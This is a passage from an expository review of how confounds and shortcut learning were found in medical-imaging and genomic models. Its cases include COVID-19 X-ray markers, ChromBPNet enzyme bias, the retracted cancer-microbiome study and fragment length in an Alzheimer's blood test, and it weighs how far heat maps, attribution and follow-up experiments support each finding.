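Some of the same researchers then searched for confounds more systematically in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They passed each X-ray through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, reduced the resulting 2,048 numbers to ten, and fitted a simple classifier to those ten. When they plotted the embeddings, the X-rays clustered by scanner. The scanner model explained 59% of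 the variation along the main axis, even though the network had never been trained on X-rays. The classifier detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78, while classifiers built in the same way identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, its manufacturer with 0.98, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79.

These results show that the embeddings contained information about the scanner, but not that the fracture classifier used it. To test whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues paired each fracture film in the test set with a film of an unbroken hip, first at random and then matching on more and more variables. The AUROC was 0.77 with random pairing and 0.76 after matching on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they added hospital variables such as scanner, department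 and order priority.

This is strong evidence that the classifier had learned very little about broken bones. It does not show how much the scanner contributed, because the last step matched many hospital variables at once. Part of the drop also came from matching on falls and other patient characteristics, which are not technical confounds. The classifier was also crude. Its ten numbers captured only 68% of the variation in the embeddings, the films had been shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and only 572 training films showed a fracture. These limits made fractures hard to detect, so the model was more likely to rely on other clues.

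Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched partners. This model first cropped each film to the hip joint, which removes any marks at the edges, and then processed the joint at much higher resolution. Its dataset also had twice as many training films and a fracture rate of 12%. The Australian data included fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but the result suggests that a fracture model need not depend on this kind of clue.

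This kind of shortcut can mislead a doctor even when it makes the model more accurate. A doctor who knows that a patient has had a fall may add that to the model's score, without realising that the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as though the two were independent. Counting some of the evidence twice lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together to 0.84.

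*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues, tested whether gentian violet, a dye used to mark skin for surgery, affected the diagnoses of a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to a medical news report, Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the markings raised the classifier's melanoma scores, so it wrongly flagged more harmless moles and its specificity fell significantly. A likely reason is that doctors mark the moles that worry them, which would make the dye more common on melanomas in the training pictures. The classifier's outputs were enough to confirm the effect of the markings, but finding out whether the training pictures caused it would require examining those pictures.

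### COVID-19: from heat maps to swapped markers

Internal analysis played a much larger part in a study of COVID-19 classifiers, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021). DeGrave and colleagues suspected a problem with the data because several groups had reported accurate classifiers after taking all their COVID-19 films from one source and all their other films from another. Any feature that distinguishes the sources, however trivial, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. This also rules out the common remedy of training a network to ignore where a film came from, because a network that ignored the source would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

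DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement. Their positive films came from a public collection of 408 images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers and from other web pages. Their negative films came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. They built a second data set that looked safer, with both kinds of film from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative films came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several hospitals and a different period.

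The researchers trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first data set did very well on held-out films from that set, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish films. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did well on held-out Spanish films and poorly on the first data set. The researchers had expected films from a single region to contain fewer confounds, but the results did not support this expectation.

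DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the drop on external films. Simpler models had the same drop, which counts against the idea that the networks were merely too flexible. The drop might also have arisen because the two data sets defined the disease differently. Journals tend to print films with obvious signs of disease, whereas a Spanish patient counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. But the drop remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish films, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

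They now had good evidence of a confound but still did not know what it was. They made heat maps with *expected gradients*, a variant of integrated gradients that averages the result over many baselines instead of using one. Averaging reduces the risk that a badly chosen baseline will hide a confound. Their baselines were COVID-negative training films, so a map showed which pixels made a film's score differ from that of a typical negative film.

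The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the two sources. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the films from publications. For one positive film, the map was brightest at the bottom corners, and for another it highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in these places. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the networks were responding to how patients were positioned and to the *projection*, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front.

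A heat map shows which parts of an image affect a classifier's prediction, but not how they would have to change to alter it. To explore this, researchers trained two networks to translate images, one making negative films look positive and the other doing the reverse. Another network learned to tell translated films from real ones, which pushed the translations to become more convincing. A penalty discouraged unnecessary changes by requiring a film translated there and back to match the original. The translators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders.

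The translators learned from the films, not from the classifiers, so their changes show how the two groups of films differ, whether or not a classifier uses those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore fed the translated films to the classifiers, which reliably gave the new diagnosis, so the translators had changed enough of what the classifiers relied on to reverse their decisions. This test cannot show which change was responsible, because the lungs and the markers changed together.

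To isolate the effect of the laterality markers, the researchers manually swapped them between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative film, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the effect on the log odds of COVID-19 implied by the model's output. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

In the illustrative pair of films, the negative film's log odds rose by 13.85 when it received the other film's marker, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and no random patch lowered them as much. The random patches serve as a control because pasting anything into an X-ray creates an unnatural edge, and a network might react to that edge alone.

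They tested patient position in a similar way, because the heat maps had often highlighted the shoulders. Shoulders tended to be at the very top of the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to its top corners raised its log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. This is one of the clearest examples of internal analysis suggesting a specific shortcut that a behavioural test then confirmed.

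DeGrave and colleagues also asked whether the external test had missed any shortcuts. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection of an X-ray, and both networks also worked well on the other data set. If men or patients X-rayed from the front are more likely to have COVID-19 in both data sets, a classifier can use that information in both, which raises its external score. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease, since half had disappeared on external X-rays and part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that still worked.

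The first half of that argument is well supported. The second half is less certain, because training a network to recognise sex shows only that the films contain that information, not that the COVID-19 classifier used it. The shoulder experiment is better evidence because it changed the classifier's output, and the difference in shoulder position appeared in both data sets. However, the experiment didn't measure how much of the external score depended on shoulder position.

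### Heat maps without a follow-up experiment

Later COVID-19 researchers had better data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published models on 20,515 films from 25 British hospital centres in the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. Many of the original papers had reported AUROCs above 0.90. On held-out films from the same database, the retrained models scored between 0.63 and 0.75. They did about as well in Leeds, which had supplied no training films (0.65 to 0.78), and somewhat worse at a hospital in Granada, Spain (0.59 to 0.71).

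The similar results in Leeds suggest that marks specific to individual hospitals did not help the models much. This test would not reveal a confound common to all British hospitals, and projection is an obvious candidate. Staff film patients from the front when they are too ill to get into the standard position. In the training data, 83% of the positive films and 65% of the negative ones were taken from the front. A model using only projection would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.83 − 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.59 on films with these proportions, so projection could account for some of the best model's 0.75 but not for most of it.

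Harkness and colleagues applied two kinds of heat map to the best model's correct positive predictions. Grad-CAM weights each activation map in a late layer by the gradient of the class score and sums the results. It highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart, whose appearance varies with projection. A finer map based on pixel gradients also highlighted written annotations, heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes. The model wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 more often in films taken from the front, which is consistent with it using projection.

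The evidence also fits other explanations. Patients who cannot stand for an X-ray are more likely to have some other lung disease, and the models often mistook other kinds of pneumonia for COVID-19. The Spanish results are just as ambiguous. All the films from Granada were taken from behind, and the best model found only 30% of the positive cases there, compared with 65% in Leeds. This could be because the model treated that projection as a sign of health. But 76 of the 426 positive films from Granada showed no disease that a radiologist could see, and almost any model would miss those. Without an experiment like the marker swap, the heat maps cannot show which explanation is right.

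The study tested a popular defence against shortcuts, cropping each film to the lungs. The three best models, retrained on cropped films, did slightly worse in Leeds, and two of them did slightly better in Granada. Harkness and colleagues think the loss in Leeds came from removing annotations that the models had been using. Cropping left tubes, wires and bones in view, and the heat maps still highlighted them. After retraining, the best model also made more false diagnoses on films taken from the front, and its error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 40% to 51%. Cropping can remove a marker in a corner but has little effect on a confound that affects the whole image.

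Cell microscopy researchers face a similar problem, but with too many heat maps to inspect individually. Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024), in *Grad-CAMO*, trained a network to predict which of six doses of a drug, including zero, a liver cell had received. The dataset contained three-dimensional images of 52,311 cells, and each input was a small block of the image centred on one cell. The aim was to use the network's embeddings to describe individual cells. The network predicted the dose correctly for 85% of the cells in wells not used in training.

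The embeddings gave the first warning. They clustered by dose, as intended, but also by which of four places in the well the camera had photographed, and a standard correction for batch effects did not remove this. Grad-CAM maps then showed the network concentrating on the central cell in some images, on a neighbouring cell in others, and sometimes on apparently empty background. To measure how often this happened, the researchers computed a score for each cell:

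Grad-CAMO score = heat-map total inside the cell's outline ÷ heat-map total in the whole block

A score of 1 means that the heat map lies entirely within the cell. The average was 0.26, and only 30% of the cells scored above 0.25, the threshold that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose for meaningful overlap. They conclude that the network often relies on parts of the image outside the cell.

These numbers make the finding look clearer than it is. All the cells in a well received the same dose, so a neighbouring cell is real biological evidence of the dose, even though a description of the central cell shouldn't draw on it. The score also depends on how much of the block the cell fills. If it fills a fifth, a uniform heat map scores 0.2. Background noise would be a true technical confound, but the researchers did not blank out the background to see whether accuracy fell.

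The plate layout is another reason for suspicion. Each dose had its own row, with one well used for training and the neighbouring well for testing. Anything that varied from row to row would therefore predict the dose in both wells, so the 85% accuracy doesn't rule out that the model relied on row differences. If the doses had been arranged differently in the test wells, row differences learned in training would not have predicted the test doses.

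### A cue that heat maps could not locate

Heat maps have also failed to find a cue that was certainly there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is impossible. The networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Race is not a technical confound, but networks may recognise it partly from technical traces of how hospitals take X-rays.

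The researchers searched for the cue in many ways. Heat maps did not consistently highlight any part of the body. Covering the highlighted areas lowered performance, but the AUROC was still at least 0.67. When they divided the films into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole film. Networks could still identify race after a filter had removed so much of the coarse structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were looking at an X-ray. Images of 4 by 4 pixels still contained some information about race.

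Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65, so these factors did not explain the networks' performance. Networks trained on films from a single type of machine or a single hospital still recognised race. Gichoya and colleagues took this as evidence against the explanation that the networks relied on local differences in how staff produced the images.

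Later work suggests that image acquisition may help explain how models identify race from chest x-rays. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the spatial structure of each image and kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. These counts alone carried information about race. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in average brightness, but the counts keep much more detail than an average. Shades of grey depend on the patient's body as well as on exposure and image processing, so either could explain the result.

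*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the settings used to take and process an x-ray affect how well a network recognises race. Reducing their influence also reduces a bias in which the models miss disease more often in underserved groups. This is compatible with the earlier tests on a single machine, because one machine can run at different settings for different patients. The settings explain part of the network's ability to recognise race, and the rest may still come from patients' bodies.

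The heat maps may still have been accurate in this case. If a cue is spread across the whole film, an accurate map will be spread out too, and viewers won't be able to identify the cue from it. The same would be true of the slight colour shifts between scanners that Pahde and colleagues describe.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) combine heat maps from the whole test set. They criticise the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time and assuming that the shortcut will be visible. Their method divides every image into regions and ranks the regions by importance across the test set for three models: the suspect model, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute. If the suspect model's ranking resembles the attribute model's in ways that the balanced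 model's does not, the suspect model may be using the attribute.

Achara and colleagues report that these comparisons change with how strongly the attribute and the label are associated in training, and can distinguish a local cue from a diffuse one. They tested the method on sex and gender in chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, but not on scanners or hospital marks. It could be applied to scanners in the same way, but someone would first have to suspect the scanner and have a record of which one took each image. They also acknowledge that the method's evidence is correlational.

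### What published cases leave out

These cases can't establish how often internal analysis finds a confound, because unsuccessful searches are rarely published. If a team makes heat maps and sees only lungs highlighted, it usually leaves no record, whether the model was sound or the maps missed something. The negative results that were published accompanied more notable findings. The clean result for the Australian hip fracture model appeared in a paper about a model that failed the same test, and the unsuccessful search for the source of race information was published because the networks' ability to detect race was so surprising.

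Three of the teams had reason to suspect a confound before they interpreted their models. Zech and colleagues already had a performance gap between hospitals to explain, DeGrave and colleagues distrusted the data before they trained a network, and Badgeley and colleagues knew about the pneumonia result. The microscopy study comes closest to discovering a confound through internal analysis, since its embeddings and heat maps revealed signs of a problem while test accuracy looked good, but it is also one of the cases in which nobody confirmed the shortcut by experiment. In these studies, no researchers gave heat maps to people who had no reason for suspicion and recorded what they noticed.

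People may read a map differently if they already distrust the model. When a map highlighted the diaphragm in a COVID-19 X-ray, DeGrave and colleagues took it as a sign of patient positioning, partly because they already knew that the model failed elsewhere. A developer who trusted the model might have thought the same map showed a subtle effect of the disease. Visible marks, such as the metal token in the pneumonia study, also attract attention because they are easy to name.

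Simpler methods, without a neural network, could have found some of these marks. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the films in each collection, the averages showed differences in markers and borders. But averages cannot show which differences a classifier uses. The heat maps narrowed down the candidates, and swapping the markers showed that at least one candidate could change the diagnosis.

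## Case studies: sequencing and laboratory artifacts in genomic models

Sequencing data carry traces of the laboratory work behind them, but nobody can spot these by eye, unlike a metal token on an X-ray. In a typical experiment, laboratory staff extract DNA from a sample, break it into fragments, attach short synthetic pieces called adapters, and copy the result many times. A machine then outputs the sequences of the fragments, known as *reads*. Software matches the reads to a reference genome and counts how many fall at each location. Analysts usually normalise these counts to compare samples from different laboratories.

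Every step of preparing and sequencing a sample can affect the data. *Metadata-guided feature disentanglement for functional genomics* (Rakowski, Monti and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of this variation, including the enzymes that cut the DNA, the choice of adapter, the copying method, the laboratory and the vendor. Stray microbes from staff and equipment also end up in the reads. *The Cancer Microbiome Atlas* (Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a large American collection of tumour samples, the microbes equally common in every type of sample were mostly contaminants, and their signature differed between sequencing centres. Normalisation is supposed to remove such differences, but it can also introduce new ones.

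### Enzyme preferences in models of accessible DNA

Most of the DNA in a cell is tightly packed around proteins. Where it is open, or *accessible*, proteins called transcription factors can bind to it and turn genes up or down. Each factor recognises a short sequence pattern, its *motif*. Two common experiments use enzymes to map accessible regions. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, which inserts adapters into open DNA, and DNase-seq uses DNase-I, which cuts it. Many cuts in a region mean it is accessible. A bound transcription factor shields the few bases under it, which leaves a small dip in the number of cuts, called a *footprint*.

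Both enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, so a network that predicts cuts from DNA sequence can learn the enzyme's sequence bias along with transcription factor motifs. The usual test on held-out chromosomes does not reveal this, because the same enzyme cut those chromosomes too.

*ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) started with a network that reads 2,114 bases and predicts both the total number of cuts in a 1,000-base stretch and how they are distributed along it (the *profile*). On held-out chromosomes from one human cell line, the network distinguished accessible regions from background with an AUROC of 0.98 for each of the two experiments, which gave no sign of a problem.

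DeepLIFT, an attribution method, scored how much each base contributed to the two predictions, the total count and the profile. A second program took the high-scoring snippets from 30,000 randomly chosen accessible regions, aligned them, and grouped similar ones into motifs. The motifs that contributed to the total count matched well-known transcription factors. Several of those that contributed to the ATAC-seq profile matched no known factor, and the most prominent of these closely resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers. The DNase-seq network had also learned an enzyme motif, but it was rarer and had less influence.

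Biologists already knew about the cutting preferences of both enzymes and had written software to correct for them. Attribution showed that this network had learned the preferences, and that they affected its predicted profile but not its predicted total count. Measuring accuracy could not have shown this, because learning where Tn5 tends to cut makes the predicted profile more accurate.

To remove the effect, Pampari and colleagues trained a smaller network, the *bias model*, on background regions. Few transcription factors bind there, so the position of the cuts mostly reflects the enzyme. In accessible regions, the bias model predicted the shape of the profile fairly well but not the total count (correlation of −0.16). This agrees with the attribution results.

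If some of a bias model's background regions contain bound transcription factors, the model would learn real biology and the correction would remove it. The researchers therefore ran the same attribution and motif search on the bias model, and set the threshold for background regions so that the model learned only enzyme preferences and simple repetitive patterns. At a site bound by the transcription factor CTCF, for example, the CTCF motif made no detectable contribution to the bias model's output.

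The final network, ChromBPNet, combines the bias model with a larger network. Training first scales the bias model's predictions to fit the data, without changing what that model has learned, and then fits the larger network to whatever the bias model leaves unexplained. The user disconnects the bias model to get corrected predictions. With both parts connected, ChromBPNet predicted held-out data as well as the original network did, so comparing their accuracy did not show whether the separation had worked.

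In the motif search on a second cell line, Tn5 motifs dominated the explanations of the uncorrected profile and were absent from those of the corrected one. Because an attribution method can miss things, the researchers also tested the network's behaviour by inserting a motif into many random sequences and averaging the predicted profiles. Tn5 motifs changed the uncorrected profiles but not the corrected ones. The researchers repeated the test with the motif of GATA1, a transcription factor that this cell line does not produce. The uncorrected network still predicted a GATA1 footprint, identical to the one from the bias model, while the corrected network predicted none.

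Comparing the two experiments provides evidence that does not depend on any explanation method. ATAC-seq and DNase-seq measure the same accessibility with different enzymes, so networks trained separately on each should agree more closely once the enzymes' effects are removed. Pampari and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles, to measure disagreement across 30,000 regions that were accessible in both experiments.

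| Profiles compared | Distance between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq |
|---|---|
| Measured | 0.81 |
| Predicted, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| Predicted, corrected | 0.26 |

The first drop comes from the networks smoothing out sparse data, and only the second from the correction. After the correction, footprints of different transcription factors still differed in depth, and the depths had a correlation of 0.98 between the two experiments, so the two profiles did not agree simply because the correction had flattened them both.

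The same checks exposed weaknesses in other corrections. Networks trained on data corrected with either of two established programs, TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, still showed enzyme motifs. A bias model trained on DNA stripped of its proteins also did worse than one trained on background regions. Pampari and colleagues advise checking the explanations again for each new data set, because laboratory protocols differ. This matters for projects that report motifs as results, because an enzyme's sequence preference could easily be mistaken for the motif of an unknown transcription factor. For example, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, interpreted ChromBPNet models of 189 fetal cell types to compile a catalogue of 508 motifs.

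### Sorting features by what is known about each experiment

ChromBPNet's method requires a known confound and a set of regions where it acts almost alone. There is no such set for the year of an experiment or the facility that ran it. Rakowski and colleagues tried to separate technical from biological features using only the descriptions that accompany each experiment, its *metadata*. They trained a network to predict the results of 2,106 experiments in ENCODE, a public collection, from stretches of 1,152 bases. The network turns each stretch into a list of features and splits the list in half. Its prediction for one experiment is

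p = σ(s₁ · w₁ + s₂ · w₂ + b)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two halves of the feature list, b is a constant for that experiment, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The weights w₁ depend only on biological metadata, such as the tissue and the stage of life. The weights w₂ depend only on technical metadata, such as the facility and the year. Biological differences between experiments can therefore affect the prediction only through s₁, and technical differences only through s₂. To keep the halves from duplicating each other, two helper networks try to predict each half from the other, and the main network pays a penalty when they succeed.

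The researchers then used the features to recognise enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that boost gene activity. Simple classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.68 with the biological features, 0.62 with the technical ones and 0.67 with both. Features from an ordinary network also scored 0.68, so the separation neither improved nor reduced accuracy. The second task was to find genetic variants that affect gene activity. At the strictest cutoff, the biological features found 1.43 times as many as expected by chance, compared with 1.32 for the technical features and 1.42 for the ordinary network.

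Rakowski and colleagues worry that ordinary classifiers may rest on artifacts, because technical features predict enhancers almost as well as biological ones. But the technical half may contain biology. They count the type of experiment as technical, although it largely determines what the experiment measures. DNase-seq, for instance, measures chromatin accessibility. In their own attribution maps, the features for experiment type respond to CTCF motifs. The split between the halves also depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, the two halves scored 0.67 and 0.66, so they were hardly distinct, and with the largest penalty they scored 0.58 and 0.56. A feature in the technical half is therefore worth examining, but it may not be an artifact.

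### Microbes that were not in the tumours

Normalisation created the confound in one of the most prominent cases in genomics. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of sequenced samples from 33 types of cancer. Its creators sequenced the samples to study the patients' DNA, but some reads did not match the human genome and might have come from bacteria or viruses. The team compared these reads with a database of microbial genomes, counted the matches for 1,993 genera, and normalised the counts to remove batch effects. Classifiers trained on the normalised counts could identify 32 of the 33 cancers, mostly with an accuracy of 95 to 100%.

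The first doubts about the classifiers came from their features. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reported that many classifiers depended on microbes known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments. The most important genus for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*, which Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, identified as a shrimp virus in an interview with Retraction Watch (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA*, 2024).

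An odd feature can have an innocent explanation, such as a mislabelled relative of a human virus. Gihawi and colleagues did not consider the implausible microbes a fatal flaw in themselves. They compared the counts before and after normalisation.

| Genus | What the classifier had to recognise | Reads before normalisation | Values after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hepandensovirus* | Adrenocortical carcinoma among all cancers | None in any of the 79 carcinoma samples | 71 of the 79 share one value, which is rare elsewhere |
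| *Mulikevirus* | Head and neck tumours, against normal tissue | None in any of the 906 head and neck samples | Nearly all tumours are higher than the normal samples |
| *Thiorhodospira* | One type of kidney tumour, against normal tissue | None in 85 samples, one read each in 7 | Tumours and normal samples barely overlap |

Normalisation had turned identical zeros into values that differed by diagnosis. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any *Hepandensovirus* reads, and it had two. Yet a simple cutoff on the virus's normalised value identifies 90% of the adrenocortical carcinomas and wrongly flags only 77 other samples. Held-out testing could not detect this problem because the held-out samples came from the same normalised table.

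To test whether these examples were rare accidents, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the published normalised values and ran the original team's code on the resulting table of 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. Classifiers could have learned nothing from the original zeros, but with the normalised values they had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90, and 14 of the 32 did at least as well as the published ones. This clearly demonstrates a label leak, although the critics could not determine which step of the normalisation caused it.

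The critics also found an error in the original counts. Many draft bacterial genomes in public databases contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The 2020 study had not removed all human reads, and its database did not include the human genome, so the remaining human reads matched these mislabelled sequences. In bladder cancer, the study had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while the re-analysis found 36. In one tumour, 98.1% of the reads that matched *Streptococcus* genomes were human.

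### The reply and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that their normalisation software had never received the cancer types, but conceded that correcting for sequencing centre and hospital could have introduced this information indirectly, because the cancers were unevenly spread across both. To test whether this mattered, they trained classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres, once on the original counts and once on the normalised values. The two versions had equivalent AUROCs and gave weight to similar genera.

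This is a reasonable test, but it addresses a different question from the all-zero experiment. It shows that the original counts also contained something that distinguished the cancers, so normalisation was not the only source of signal. Classifiers trained on the pooled, normalised data could still have used the artificial values. The signal in the original counts also may not have been microbial, because samples from different hospitals can differ in handling and contamination even when one centre sequences them all.

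Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequence in only 0.97% of the microbial genomes in the database, and removing every affected genus hardly changed the classifiers' performance. They attributed the critics' much lower counts to a newer, more complete human reference genome, which filtered out more human reads. The team could not have used that reference in 2020 because it did not yet exist, but a read that matches it is still probably human. In *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain why a small share of contaminated genomes can have a large effect. The human sequences that most often end up in bacterial genomes are repeats that occur many times in human DNA, so hundreds of thousands of reads can match a single contaminated genome.

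Ge and colleagues extended the recount to 25 types of cancer and found that half of the earlier counts were at least 56 times too high. They also objected to the use of RNA data. The laboratory method used to collect these data captures RNA molecules with a long tail that bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacterial reads are almost certainly contaminants. Sepich-Poore and colleagues had reported that a classifier trained on RNA data from one centre could tell cancers apart with an average AUROC of 0.97, which they presented as support for their conclusion. If the objection is right, the result instead suggests that contamination alone can differ enough between cancers to support an accurate classifier.

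*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true. Other researchers had used the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a study that predicted patients' survival from the same table, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

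Data from outside the atlas have since provided a better test of the original claim. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) examined sequenced samples from 8,908 British patients with 22 types of cancer and found clearly distinct microbes only in colorectal tumours. Some cancers do involve microbes, such as the papillomaviruses that the study detected in oral cancers, but it did not find a distinctive signature for nearly every type.

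Inspecting the features gave the critics a reason to investigate, and almost all their other evidence came from examining the data. The list of important genera led them to *Hepandensovirus*, but they needed the counts from before normalisation to recognise the leak and the all-zero experiment to prove it. They found the inflated counts by matching the reads again, which did not involve the classifiers.

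A list of features also does little to expose artifacts unless readers question it. The critique appeared more than three years after the original paper. In the meantime, according to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen studies used the data, and some presented impossible microbes as findings. One of these studies proposed a set of 15 microbes for predicting survival in breast cancer, including *Methanothermus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor. The researchers saw which features their model used and interpreted them as biological.

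### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

A feature can be plausible both as biology and as an artifact. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a foundation model, Pleiades, on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) report that Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA with high accuracy. A classifier for the disease combines the model's embeddings of many fragments from one person into a single prediction.

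*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, investigates what this classifier relies on. Probes could recover both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the embeddings, so they did not show which of the two mattered for the diagnosis. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and used gradients to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the team because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

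Gradients also highlight suppressors, which are features that only cancel out noise. Fragment length could be a suppressor if it merely helped the classifier interpret methylation in fragments of different sizes. Goodfire therefore tested whether fragment length could predict Alzheimer's disease without the embeddings. The researchers computed seven measures of length in each of 354 genomic regions, giving 2,478 candidate features, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in resampled training data. They trained a simple classifier on 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

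| Features used | AUROC in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result for fragment length is better than chance, but with only 25 people, the true performance could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so a larger study is needed to test the claim that length generalises better. Goodfire acknowledges the small sample and says validation in larger groups is under way.

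Even a precise result would not show why length predicts the disease. Many fragments are about 167 bases long, which is the length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool plus a short linker, and disease could plausibly change how dying cells cut their DNA. But fragment length also depends on how staff handle the blood. If a tube stands too long before they separate the plasma from the cells, some white blood cells burst and release their long, intact DNA into the sample. The type of tube and the extraction method can also change the mix of lengths. If patients gave blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre next to the laboratory, fragment length could distinguish the two groups without reflecting anything about the brain.

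Some features of the study make this less likely. The patients and controls in the training group were similar in age and sex, although that does not address blood handling. The researchers also ranked the regions of the genome against one another within each person, which is more useful because it removes any change that affects every region equally. A processing delay could still matter if it affected some regions more than others. The people in the separate study had their blood collected and sequenced under other conditions, so an artifact found only in the first study should not have helped there. As with portable X-ray machines, however, this test would not detect a handling difference common to both studies.

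The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease. A confound in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would produce the same result if the Parkinson's samples did not share it.

Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability shows what drives a model's predictions, but not whether those features reflect disease or artifacts of data collection. Processing records could help distinguish the two. If the delay before separation was the same for patients and controls, or if length still predicted the disease among samples with equal delays, the delay would be a much less likely explanation for the link between length and disease. An even better test would be to split one person's blood between several tubes, process them after different delays, and measure how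 much the classifier's score changes.

### How reliable explanations are in genomics

The microbiome and Pleiades cases concern what a feature means, but a more basic problem is whether an explanation has identified the right feature. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, argue that genomics researchers rarely check. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its answers agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on judging whether the explanations made sense, and only 2.81% tested them in a laboratory. Most papers described one to three successful examples and did not mention failures.

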